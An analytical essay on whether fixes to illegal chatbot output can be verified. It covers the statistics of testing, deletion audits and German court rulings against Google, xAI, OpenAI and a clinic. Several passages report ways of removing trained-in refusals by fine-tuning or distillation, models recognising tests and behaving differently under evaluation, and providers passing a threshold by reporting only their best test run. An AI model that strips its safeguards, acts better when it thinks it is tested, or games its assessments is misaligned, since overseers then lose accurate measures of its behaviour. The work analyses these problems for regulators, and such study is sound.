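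Newer models refuse less without being more open. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. A model from April 2025 refused 25% of the time, and two from February 2026 never refused. Another AI model scored how far the answers slanted towards the government's position, and the average rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5 over the same period. Models that process images may be changing in the same way. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports refusal rates of 9% and 11% for two older Chinese models and 0.1% for the newest. Unlike a refusal, a slanted answer doesn't show users that something is missing, so it gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

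### Copies beyond the provider's reach

An output filter protects people only where the provider runs the service. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app and adapt it to new uses. The keyword lists, classifiers, system instructions and account limits stay on the developer's computers. By contrast, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that restrictions in the weights are part of every copy. The paper found that Chinese models, including open-weight ones, were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country.

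This gives the developer of an open-weight model a reason to train refusals into it before release, but that training does little about problems discovered afterwards. Suppose such a model outputs a false claim that a private citizen was convicted of murder. The developer can filter the answer out of its own chatbot the same day and publish a retrained version a few weeks later. Neither step changes the copies already downloaded. Each company that built a product on the old version would have to switch to the new one or add its own filter, and the developer may not know who those companies are.

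Refusals in the weights are not permanent either. Independent groups have trained R1 further so that it answers questions it used to avoid (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). Restrictions can also disappear through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, and found that the new model did not inherit the original's political restrictions (Albergotti, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, 2026). CTGT tested only this one pair of models and doesn't know why the restrictions didn't carry over. Still, a developer that trains its model to withhold an illegal answer can't assume that models others derive from it will also withhold that answer.

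A complaint to OpenAI from someone in Holmen's position can change what everyone sees in ChatGPT, because OpenAI controls the service. With an open-weight model, that person would have to find and contact every provider that uses it, and a private user's copy might have no provider.

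## How can anyone tell whether a correction worked?

After a provider filters, fine-tunes or edits away an illegal answer, anyone with access to the service can test whether the answer still appears. Testing can show that the answer has become rare, but no number of tests can rule out its return.

Suppose a model gives an illegal answer with probability $p$ each time, and a tester collects $n$ independent answers. The chance that none of them is illegal is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

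$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 2,000 test answers is illegal, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence, by a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If users made 10 million such requests, the service could produce up to 15,000 illegal answers without contradicting the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

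More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero. A provider would need about 3 million clean answers to support a claim of at most one failure in a million. Even at that rate, a million requests would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one recurrence, and 10 million would almost certainly produce one.

Tests are much better at detecting common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would get a clean result by luck. With 2,100 prompts, this would practically never happen for a model that fails once in 100 answers. It would happen 12% of the time for a model that fails once in 1,000, and 81% of the time for one that fails once in 10,000.

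A single correction is fairly easy to test. If a tester asked ChatGPT 3,000 times who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is and never got the murder story, the failure rate for that exact question would be below about 0.1%. A handful of attempts, like the few xAI made when it repeated Offlimits' requests to Grok, proves very little. If Grok complied with one such request in 20, it would still refuse ten in a row about 60% of the time.

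### The margin around a pass mark

China's 90% pass mark allows failures, so a tester only has to measure the rate precisely enough. For a measured share $q$ of $n$ independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 90% measured on 2,000 answers, the margin of error is 1.3 percentage points either way. Each of the two checks in SAMR's standard may use as few as 1,000 answers, which widens the margin to 1.9 points. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass a check of that size about 17% of the time. Providers assess themselves, and one that ran five independent checks on this model and reported only the best result would have about a 60% chance of passing.

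These figures hold only if each question is independent evidence. Test banks often contain families of similar questions, and a model tends to fail on several members of a family or on none. Statisticians correct for this by dividing $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions give only as much information as about 526 independent ones, and the margin grows to 2.6 points.

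### Test questions and real traffic

No one can convert a pass rate on a bank of risky questions into a failure rate for ordinary users without knowing how often users ask such questions and how closely their wording resembles the test's. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, similarity averaged 0.18 among prompts within the test sets but only 0.057 between test prompts and user queries. People who deliberately seek illegal content may write prompts more like the test's, but Kaur had no data on them. Without evidence that test prompts resemble real requests, a perfect test score does not put an upper limit on failures in real use.

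OpenAI has tried basing tests on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an existing model, removed the last answer and had a new model write it instead. Another model graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those OpenAI measured after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2), mainly because the test software differed from the live service.

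This method also needs very large samples to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Regulators normally don't have a provider's private conversations, but they could use a public collection such as WildChat, which gave Williams and colleagues less accurate but still useful predictions.

### Wording, languages and updates

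A model that answers a question safely once can still give a harmful answer if asked thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers to each.

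Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the worst rephrasing raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A provider that tests only the exact words of a complaint could therefore miss most of the problem.

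SAMR's standard requires the test bank to cover every language that a service supports, but the minimum of 2,000 questions doesn't grow with the number of languages. A service that supports 20 languages could meet the minimum with 100 questions in each. If it answered all 100 Uyghur questions acceptably, its failure rate in Uyghur could still be 3%.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system instructions during that time, which probably explains part of the variation. A provider can therefore undo a correction without releasing a new model, so it should also rerun its tests after changing instructions or filters.

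### Models that recognise a test

A model could also give better answers because a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most tests were identifiable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

It is less clear how much this changes models' behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, so the models did not simply behave better when they expected a test.

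Other evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real users' wording. GPT-5.2 labelled OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations.

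### Who decides that an answer is illegal

Every failure rate depends on the person or software that labels the answers. Nayan and colleagues looked for effects of different framings in 140 combinations of model and prompt style. They found one significant effect when they used a keyword method to label the answers, and 21 when a language model judged them.

Errors of this kind can decide whether a model passes. If a judge overlooks 30% of illegal answers and never flags a legal one, a model whose answers are legal 87% of the time would score about 91% and pass the Chinese test. Missed failures also raise the upper limit given by the rule of three. If the judge misses half of all failures, 2,000 apparently clean answers are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, not 0.15%.

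Some disagreements are about what counts as a violation, and better software will not settle them. SpaceXSI and Jess Asato, for example, disagree about whether some images of her are obviously fake. SAMR's standard has providers write down how to identify each of its 31 risks. This should make their judges more consistent, but the written definitions could still be wrong.

### Auditing a deletion

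If a law requires the provider to remove data from the model, testers have to find out whether the data still influence the weights. They often use membership inference, which looks for signs that a model has trained on a particular text, such as unusual confidence in predicting it. Testers score the deleted texts and texts the model never saw for these signs, then calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a random deleted text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test distinguishes the two groups no better than chance, and researchers commonly take this as a sign of forgetting.

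Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, checked this interpretation on models for which they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. Because the second version was not fine-tuned on those 200, its AUC should have been close to 0.5. With book excerpts and a Qwen model, it was 0.257, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. The comparison excerpts came from a different group of books, and the test was partly detecting that difference. With unseen excerpts from the same group, the AUC was 0.523.

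A good score can be just as misleading. Four settings of a gradient-ascent method brought the average AUC close to 0.5 by wrecking the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of between 13 and 49 million on texts the model should have kept. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the model to stay useful and to change mainly on the deleted texts, as it would with retraining. None of the settings they tested for three unlearning methods met all the requirements. An ordinary update that deleted nothing moved one model 13% of the way to the retrained model's result on the deleted texts.

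These models were small, and the audit covered only texts used in fine-tuning. For a web page in a large model's pre-training data, an auditor would rarely have a retrained model for comparison. Article 17 of the GDPR sets no test for whether a model still reflects the erased record.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could show the person who requested the deletion. If a comparison of the model before and after unlearning shows that it has become much less likely to produce the deleted texts but not other texts, the provider has some evidence that it acted. They scored eleven unlearning methods on this measure, as well as on forgetting, remaining ability, and whether outsiders could detect the deletion, and found that none did well on all four measures.

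The proposed solution improves the scores but makes them weaker evidence, because it trains the model to widen the gap that the audit measures. The service then drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The model that learned the person's data is still running, so this method suppresses the data rather than removing it.

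### Certifying that failures are rare

Developers usually test a model, fix what they find and test again until the results look good. Ordinary confidence limits don't account for this, because the developer can stop when the results happen to look good by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a limit on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen. This limit stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing.

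The idea goes back to the Good-Turing estimator of 1953, which estimates the chance of meeting a new species from the number of species seen exactly once. If five kinds of failure each appear once in 10,000 test conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is roughly 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. This estimate would suit a rule like the EU's ban on sexual material, under which a provider must fix reported workarounds but cannot list all the others. It does not put an upper bound on how often a known failure returns.

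For known failures, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by making failures more common. They alter the model's internal values to create a deliberately unsafe version, sample $k$ answers $x_i$ from it, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the answer's probability in the real model, and $q$ is its probability in the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so a regulator would need the provider's cooperation.

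Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a proven minimum for the probability of harmful output from a given prompt. This can help a complainant show that a correction failed, but the provider needs a proven maximum for that probability to show that the correction worked.

### Scores, records and complaints

A regulator could accept a test score, a record of the measures taken or the results of monitoring complaints as evidence that a correction worked. China's standard uses all three.

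| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | An upper limit on the failure rate for the tested version and kind of question | Other wording, later updates, errors by the judge |
| Record of measures | What the provider did, when, and why it chose that method | Whether the measures worked |
| Live complaints | Failures in real use, including ones that no tester anticipated | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

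A score is useful only if the developer also reports the counts used to calculate it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor its rounding rule. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

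Records matter most under a duty of effort. Under a duty of result, a single verified complaint can be decisive because it proves that the answer has returned. Complaints also come from real users, in their own words and languages. But failures can be common even when complaints are rare. If one false answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint, 1,000 false answers would produce no complaints about 37% of the time. People may never learn what a chatbot tells strangers about them, and Holmen found out only because he asked about himself. Drug safety has the same problem, and official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

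Complaints are more useful as a source of test questions. A provider could take the prompt from each complaint, add paraphrases in the relevant languages, and let the regulator choose some of them. It could run these prompts a few thousand times on the live service after every update, then give the regulator the exact counts, the dates and the versions tested.

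## How have courts answered the claim that recurrence cannot be ruled out?

Providers often tell courts that nobody can guarantee an answer will never recur. They are right, because even if the answer doesn't appear in any number of tests, it could still appear later. Between September 2025 and June 2026, German courts decided at least five cases in which this mattered or could have mattered. In four of them, the court ordered the provider to stop anyway, and one court treated the uncertainty as a reason for its order. German courts also consider what a provider could reasonably have done, but mostly later, when they decide whether to fine it because the answer recurred.

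### Google's overview of two publishers

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, the generated summary above the results, began with "Yes". According to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026), the overview stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It included accusations that the publisher and a subsidiary lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names and web addresses to avoid identification. It also contained advice on what to do about the supposed scam.

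Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Its main source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies.

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers demanded that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, the search still produced a largely similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews corrected the error and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision by machine learning. The judgment doesn't explain whether this meant new weights, different search sources or something else.

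The court nevertheless granted most of the injunction on 28 May, prohibiting Google from making or spreading eight listed allegations about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary. In PPC Land's (2026) English translation, the ban covers these allegations "as shown below in a Google search in a so-called AI-generated overview", followed by screenshots. It therefore applies to output and leaves Google to decide how to prevent the allegations from appearing. Each breach can cost Google up to 250,000 euros.

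The court rejected two further requests. One concerned the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. The publishers had not shown that this was false, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other concerned an allegation that appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not ban a conclusion that readers draw for themselves.

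### Why the new answer did not end the case

Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because the old text was no longer available. A German court can grant this kind of injunction only if such a risk exists, but courts presume one after a first infringement. The infringer can normally rebut the presumption only by signing a promise to pay a penalty for any repeat, and Google had not signed one.

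That would have been enough to decide the point, but the court gave a second reason in paragraph 83. Even on Google's own account, no one could safely rule out that the algorithms would display the same statements again.

The publishers thus obtained a duty of result partly because of the uncertainty that providers cite against one. An injunction protects against future harm, so the publishers would not have needed an order if Google could have proved that the accusations would not reappear. A provider can't easily argue both that it has solved the problem and that nobody can promise it won't return. xAI faced the same difficulty in the Amsterdam case about Grok.

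Still, the court's standard is severe, since even millions of clean test answers would not "safely rule out" a repeat. Test results alone would probably not have prevented the injunction against Google. The signed promise is also riskier for Google than for a newspaper, because an editor can make sure that a sentence is never printed again, while Google's system writes new text for each search. Providers may well refuse to sign such promises and let courts issue orders instead.

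OpenAI answered Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint much as Google answered the publishers, by pointing out that it had since updated its models. If Holmen could bring a similar claim in a German court, that answer would probably not be enough. He also wouldn't have to show what remained in the models' weights, because the possibility of a repeat would suffice.

### What Google could have checked

Google had hoped for more lenient rules. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, ruled that a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the existence of searchengines, and that people need them to use the internet. In a 2013 case about autocomplete suggestions, the same court had held an operator responsible for failing to prevent harm only where prevention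 was possible and reasonable, a limit that works much like a feasibility clause.

LG München I held that these rules did not fit AI Overviews. The overview answered in its own words and structure, and it made claims that no linked page made. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and Google as directly responsible for it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* calls this theory of liability unusual, though it considers the falsehood itself ordinary.

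The court also had a practical reason. No website had made the accusation, so the publishers had none to sue. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to stop a false statement that takes some research to disprove, even if it did a company real damage.

The court did not need to consider feasibility once it had classified the overview as Google's own statement, but it still discussed what Google was able to do. In paragraph 39, it found that Google could check its overviews, at least through control mechanisms, by comparing them with the pages they were based on. In paragraph 45, it accepted that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. This did not help Google, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google still had not made the comparison.

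The comparison looks quite feasible for this error. Software that checks whether each cited page supports each sentence would have had a good chance of detecting that the law firm's article was about someone else. It would not catch false claims that appear in the source. If Google applied it to every search, it would also block some accurate overviews. After a complaint, though, Google only has to check the overviews for a few searches, which a person could do in an afternoon.

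Google's broadest argument was that such liability would make AI in search engines impossible. The court dismissed this argument (paragraph 44) because Google had raised it at the hearing without explanation or evidence. The court also pointed out that people can search perfectly well without AI Overviews.

This finding rests on what Google failed to show, so it is weak evidence of what such liability would actually cost. The case was an application for interim relief, in which the parties rely mainly on documents and sworn statements because the court has to decide quickly. Google might do better on appeal if it presented measured error rates and the cost of checks. It told Reuters that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned narrow errors, not the way AI Overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision appears to be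 public.

### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court refused an injunction against the same kind of product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to a search engine's AI summaries, which listed cheaper imitations of its brands when users asked for "scent twins" of particular perfumes. The court noted that the system writes a new text for every search, so nobody can reliably repeat an answer.

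Under EU trade mark law, a brand owner can stop only someone who "uses" the brand. Use requires control, because a ban makes sense only against someone who can end the use. The Berlin court concluded that the operator had no decisive influence over the summaries, because their content depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the search.

This reasoning is the best support for providers in these cases. It implies that if nobody determines what a system writes, a court can't order anyone to stop it. The Munich court had said nearly the opposite, that only Google can influence the algorithms behind its overviews.

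Each court was partly right. No employee chose to recommend imitation perfumes or to accuse a publisher of fraud. But a search engine operator can stop its summaries from mentioning a brand, or switch them off for certain searches, without controlling everything else the system writes. The Berlin court asked who shapes the content and paid little attention to who could block it, which weakens its reasoning because its own test was whether the operator could end the use.

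The two courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The Berlin summaries accurately reported what websites said about imitation perfumes, while the Munich overview contained an accusation that no website had made. The perfume company had also expressly said that its case was not about whether the operator had failed to act after learning of an infringement. A brand owner who complained first and then sued over the operator's failure to act might get a different result.

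### One post and one chatbot

The earliest of the five cases is much simpler, because the provider offered no defence. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaigning association Campact, with the claim that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court issued an order on 23 September that prohibited xAI from making or spreading the claim and threatened fines of up to 250,000 euros.

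xAI had the chance to respond but submitted nothing on whether the claim was true. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Grok itself described its statements as based on facts, so users would take them seriously, and xAI had adopted them by presenting them on its account.

The order bans the statement "as happened" in that one reply on X. It reproduces the whole list and underlines the forbidden part, presumably the line about Campact. The post was still online when the court ruled, so xAI first had to delete a stored copy, which is easy. But the order also forbids xAI to make the claim again, and deleting the post does not prevent a repeat. It is less clear whether the order would cover a private answer in Grok's app, because the court relied on how xAI presented the post on a public account.

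xAI did not argue that it was unable to prevent a repeat, so the Hamburg court did not have to answer that claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* lists the order's current status as unknown, and no later ruling in the case appears to be public.

A company that merely uses a chatbot can be liable as well. Aesthetify runs a website for a medical practice, where a chatbot answered patients' questions and booked appointments. The chatbot told users that the company's two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, among other titles they did not hold. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports.

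The Hamm court held that the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. This rules out a defence that many providers would like to use, since a language model can produce a false statement without any false source. The rule is demanding for a small business like Aesthetify, which may have had no way to change the underlying model. But it could correct the chatbot's instructions, add a filter for specialist titles or have the software give fixed answers about the doctors' qualifications. If none of these worked well enough, it could take the chatbot off its website. The court allowed an appeal because the question was new, so the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may soon have to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes.

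### Song lyrics in the weights

These orders all concern what a system displays, but a copyright ruling from November 2025 extended to the model itself. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), roughly "unlawful copying through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

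Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a certain song were, and it answered without searching the web. It reproduced large parts of some songs and shorter passages of others, such as a chorus or the first four lines of a verse, sometimes with invented lines.

The court issued two bans. The first forbids OpenAI to copy the lyrics "in whole or in part" in language models without GEMA's consent, "as happened in models 4 and 4o". The second forbids it to reproduce the lyrics or make them available in a chatbot's output. A working output filter could satisfy the second ban, and a filter for nine known texts is fairly easy to build. But the model behind the filter would still contain the lyrics, so OpenAI would be violating the first ban.

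OpenAI objected that its models contain no lyrics, only relationships between tokens learned from the training data as a whole. The court considered this irrelevant because, for copyright purposes, it was enough that the model could generate text in which the lyrics were recognisable. The court compared the weights with an MP3 file, which is still a copy of the music although it discards part of the sound, and with a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. GEMA did not have to show where in the model a song was.

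The output itself was the evidence, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance in reply to such simple questions. OpenAI tried to show that users can provoke almost any output. It gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles whose answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that these elaborate instructions had little in common with GEMA's questions and, if anything, made GEMA's case more plausible.

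This reasoning conflicts with the view of Hamburg's data protection authority that a model's weights do not contain personal data, although the two bodies were applying different laws. It would also be hard to extend to Holmen, because the model learned to repeat existing song lyrics, whereas nobody has found a text from which ChatGPT could have memorised the murder story.

### Six months to train a new model

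The judgment lists as a background fact, in OpenAI's favour, that researchers have found no complete way to stop a model from generating memorised text or to keep all such text from users. OpenAI added that nobody can undo training and that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn particular content. It warned that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany, and it wanted at least six months to adapt if the court issued an order.

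The court refused to give OpenAI any time to comply with the ban. GEMA had sent a formal warning on 6 November 2024, so OpenAI had known about the problem for more than a year. By OpenAI's own account, training a new model takes six months, and the court concluded that it could already have trained one. OpenAI could also avoid the ban by paying for a licence. The court was not persuaded by the argument that the public would lose an important technology, since other companies offer language models.

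The court's answer to OpenAI's claim that it could not edit the model was therefore that it should replace the model. This fits the technical evidence better than an order to unlearn nine songs would have, because only retraining is certain to remove the influence of training data. OpenAI's claim about unlearning was roughly right if it meant that unlearning cannot guarantee removal, but too strong if it meant that a developer cannot make the lyrics much less likely to appear.

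But the court did not address some difficulties. A new model will lack the lyrics only if OpenAI finds and removes the copies in its training data, and popular lyrics appear on many websites, often in fragments or with errors. The case also involved only nine songs. If other rights holders won similar orders one after another, OpenAI could not start a new six-month training run for each. It would have to clear the rights to lyrics in general or keep them out of the training data, and the same would apply to poems and news articles.

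Companies also replace their models anyway, so doing so is less drastic than it sounds. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 in ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, before the court ruled, and introduced GPT-5 that August. The ban mentions GPT-4 and GPT-4o as examples but covers language models in general, so a successor that can reproduce the same lyrics would presumably breach it too.

GEMA can enforce each of the two bans during the appeal if it provides 200,000 euros as security for any losses OpenAI suffers should OpenAI win. OpenAI had asked for much higher security, based on about 18 months of lost profit in Germany. The court said that at most six months could count, because OpenAI would have to limit its losses by training a new model, and that OpenAI had not properly substantiated even those losses. The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court and appears to be undecided.

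| Case | What the court prohibited | What the ban applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | The claim about federal funding, as posted by Grok's account | Output | Interim order; current status unclear |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Copying nine lyrics in language models, and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers | Weights and output | Under appeal |
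| Consumer association v. Aesthetify, Hamm | False specialist titles in a chatbot's answers | Output | Court allowed an appeal; no further ruling known |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Fifteen listed allegations, as shown in AI Overviews | Output | Interim order; Google announced an appeal |
| Perfume company v. search engine, Berlin | Nothing | – | Application refused |

### When a repeat leads to a fine

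If Google's overviews again contained accusations against the publishers, the publishers would have to document the new overview and apply to the court. The court would decide whether Google had breached the order and how much it should pay the state, up to 250,000 euros.

Google could not defend itself by pointing out that the wording had changed, because German courts extend a ban of this kind to statements that are the same in substance. This extension is essential for a system that rarely generates the same sentence twice. An overview that warned of "hidden subscriptions" instead of "subscription traps" would very probably breach the ban.

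As LG München I explains, a court can issue an injunction against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, whether or not they were at fault. A fine for violating the injunction is different because it punishes past conduct as well as encouraging future obedience. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1966 that a court may impose one only if the company was at fault, though negligence is enough. In practice, to avoid a fine, the company must have done what was possible and reasonable to prevent a repeat.

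German law thus combines the two kinds of duty by requiring a result but making the fine depend on effort. The German orders also let the court match the amount to the seriousness of the fault, whereas the Amsterdam order about Grok sets a fixed sum for each day of non-compliance.

Suppose that Google switches off AI Overviews for searches that include the publishers' names, but a software update later removes the block by mistake and the accusation returns. If Google did not run its tests again after the update, a court would probably find it negligent. Suppose instead that Google leaves the overviews on, has software compare each one with its sources, and runs thousands of test searches after every change. If the accusation then appears once, in reply to an unusual question, Google has a much better defence.

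Even then, the publishers could argue that Google should have switched the overviews off for their names. Doing so would almost certainly stop the answers from recurring, and users would still see the ordinary search results. Warning that an answer might recur can also count against a provider, because it shows that the provider foresaw the breach. The defence is strongest when the provider has no easy and reliable way to block the output completely.

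Such a block is more disruptive in a chatbot than in a search engine because users get no answer at all, as with OpenAI's filter on the name Brian Hood. A court would have to decide whether the block is still a reasonable measure. None of the orders described here appears to have led to a published decision on a fine, so providers don't yet know how much blocking German courts expect.

The GEMA judgment suggests that pleading ignorance will rarely help a provider. The court had to consider negligence because German copyright law lets an infringer who is not at fault pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause disproportionate harm. This could have helped a provider that was unable to change its model, but the court found OpenAI at least negligent. Researchers had extracted passages of training data from its older model GPT-2 in 2021, OpenAI had confirmed that the passages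 were genuine, and one of its own employees had co-written the study. OpenAI also could not rely on the law being unsettled, because it had to expect that a court might disagree with its view.

If GEMA enforces the ban on copies in the model, OpenAI will gain little by arguing that it could not predict a particular answer. OpenAI breaches the order as long as the model contains the lyrics, even if nobody asks for them. OpenAI would be at fault for continuing to run a model that it knows can recite the songs, which it can stop doing at any time.

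## Should a law demand what providers cannot guarantee?

German courts order a provider to achieve a result but fine it only if it was at fault. A legislature writing a new rule must also decide how to treat a provider that did its best and failed. Legal philosophers argued about this question long before chatbots existed, and American carmakers faced a similar demand in the 1970s.

### Impossible or only uncertain

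Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules can work as law only if people can find, understand and obey them. A rule that commands the impossible cannot guide anyone. Officials must then either punish people who could not have obeyed or ignore breaches and so erode respect for the law.

An absolute ban on illegal output comes close to demanding the impossible. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures makes no allowance for occasional failures, so every large chatbot in the country probably breaches it regularly. The authorities can't suspend them all, so they have to choose which ones to suspend, and the text of the law treats a careful provider as just as guilty as a careless one. Police also enforce speed limits selectively, but any driver can keep to the limit, whereas no provider can guarantee that its chatbot will never produce illegal output.

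Fuller thought that strict liability (liability regardless of fault) also demands the impossible. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, considers this a mistake. Someone whose blasting kills a bystander could have bought less dynamite, and a landlord whose tenant deals drugs could have picked another tenant. Both could have avoided the harm, but at the time they had no way to make sure that they would.

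Most providers are in the same position. xAI could have withdrawn Grok's image editing, and Google could have stopped generating overviews about the two Munich publishers, so both could have complied, even if doing so was expensive. This reply gets weaker as the provider has to withdraw more. A chatbot that must never state a falsehood about anyone would have to stop discussing people. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so it can be sure of complying only by not publishing the weights. An absolute duty would then be a ban on open release, and a legislature that wants such a ban should adopt it openly.

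Gardner still thinks the lack of assurance is a problem. He takes the better objection from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought people should be able to predict when the law will punish them and avoid punishment through their own choices. Gardner gives this objection less weight in private law because when a civil court spares a provider from paying damages, the person the provider harmed bears the loss. Sparing a criminal defendant prison does not shift the sentence to the victim in this way.

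There is good reason to let the standard of liability depend on the remedy. Strict liability is easier to defend for damages and injunctions than for punitive fines. German law on injunctions roughly follows this division. Minnesota's nudification ban doesn't seem to, since even a careful provider can face penalties.

### Who pays for the remaining failures

The economic case for strict liability is that the provider profits from the service and usually knows the cheapest way to reduce the harm. Suppose that each month an image-editing feature earns 1 million euros, good filters cost 200,000 euros, and the illegal images that still get through cause 900,000 euros of harm. Under a duty of effort, the provider buys the filters and keeps 800,000 euros, while the victims bear the harm. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay for the harm and would lose 100,000 euros, so it would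 look for a better filter, restrict the feature or drop it. The victims have no such options. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, could not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing a murder conviction for him.

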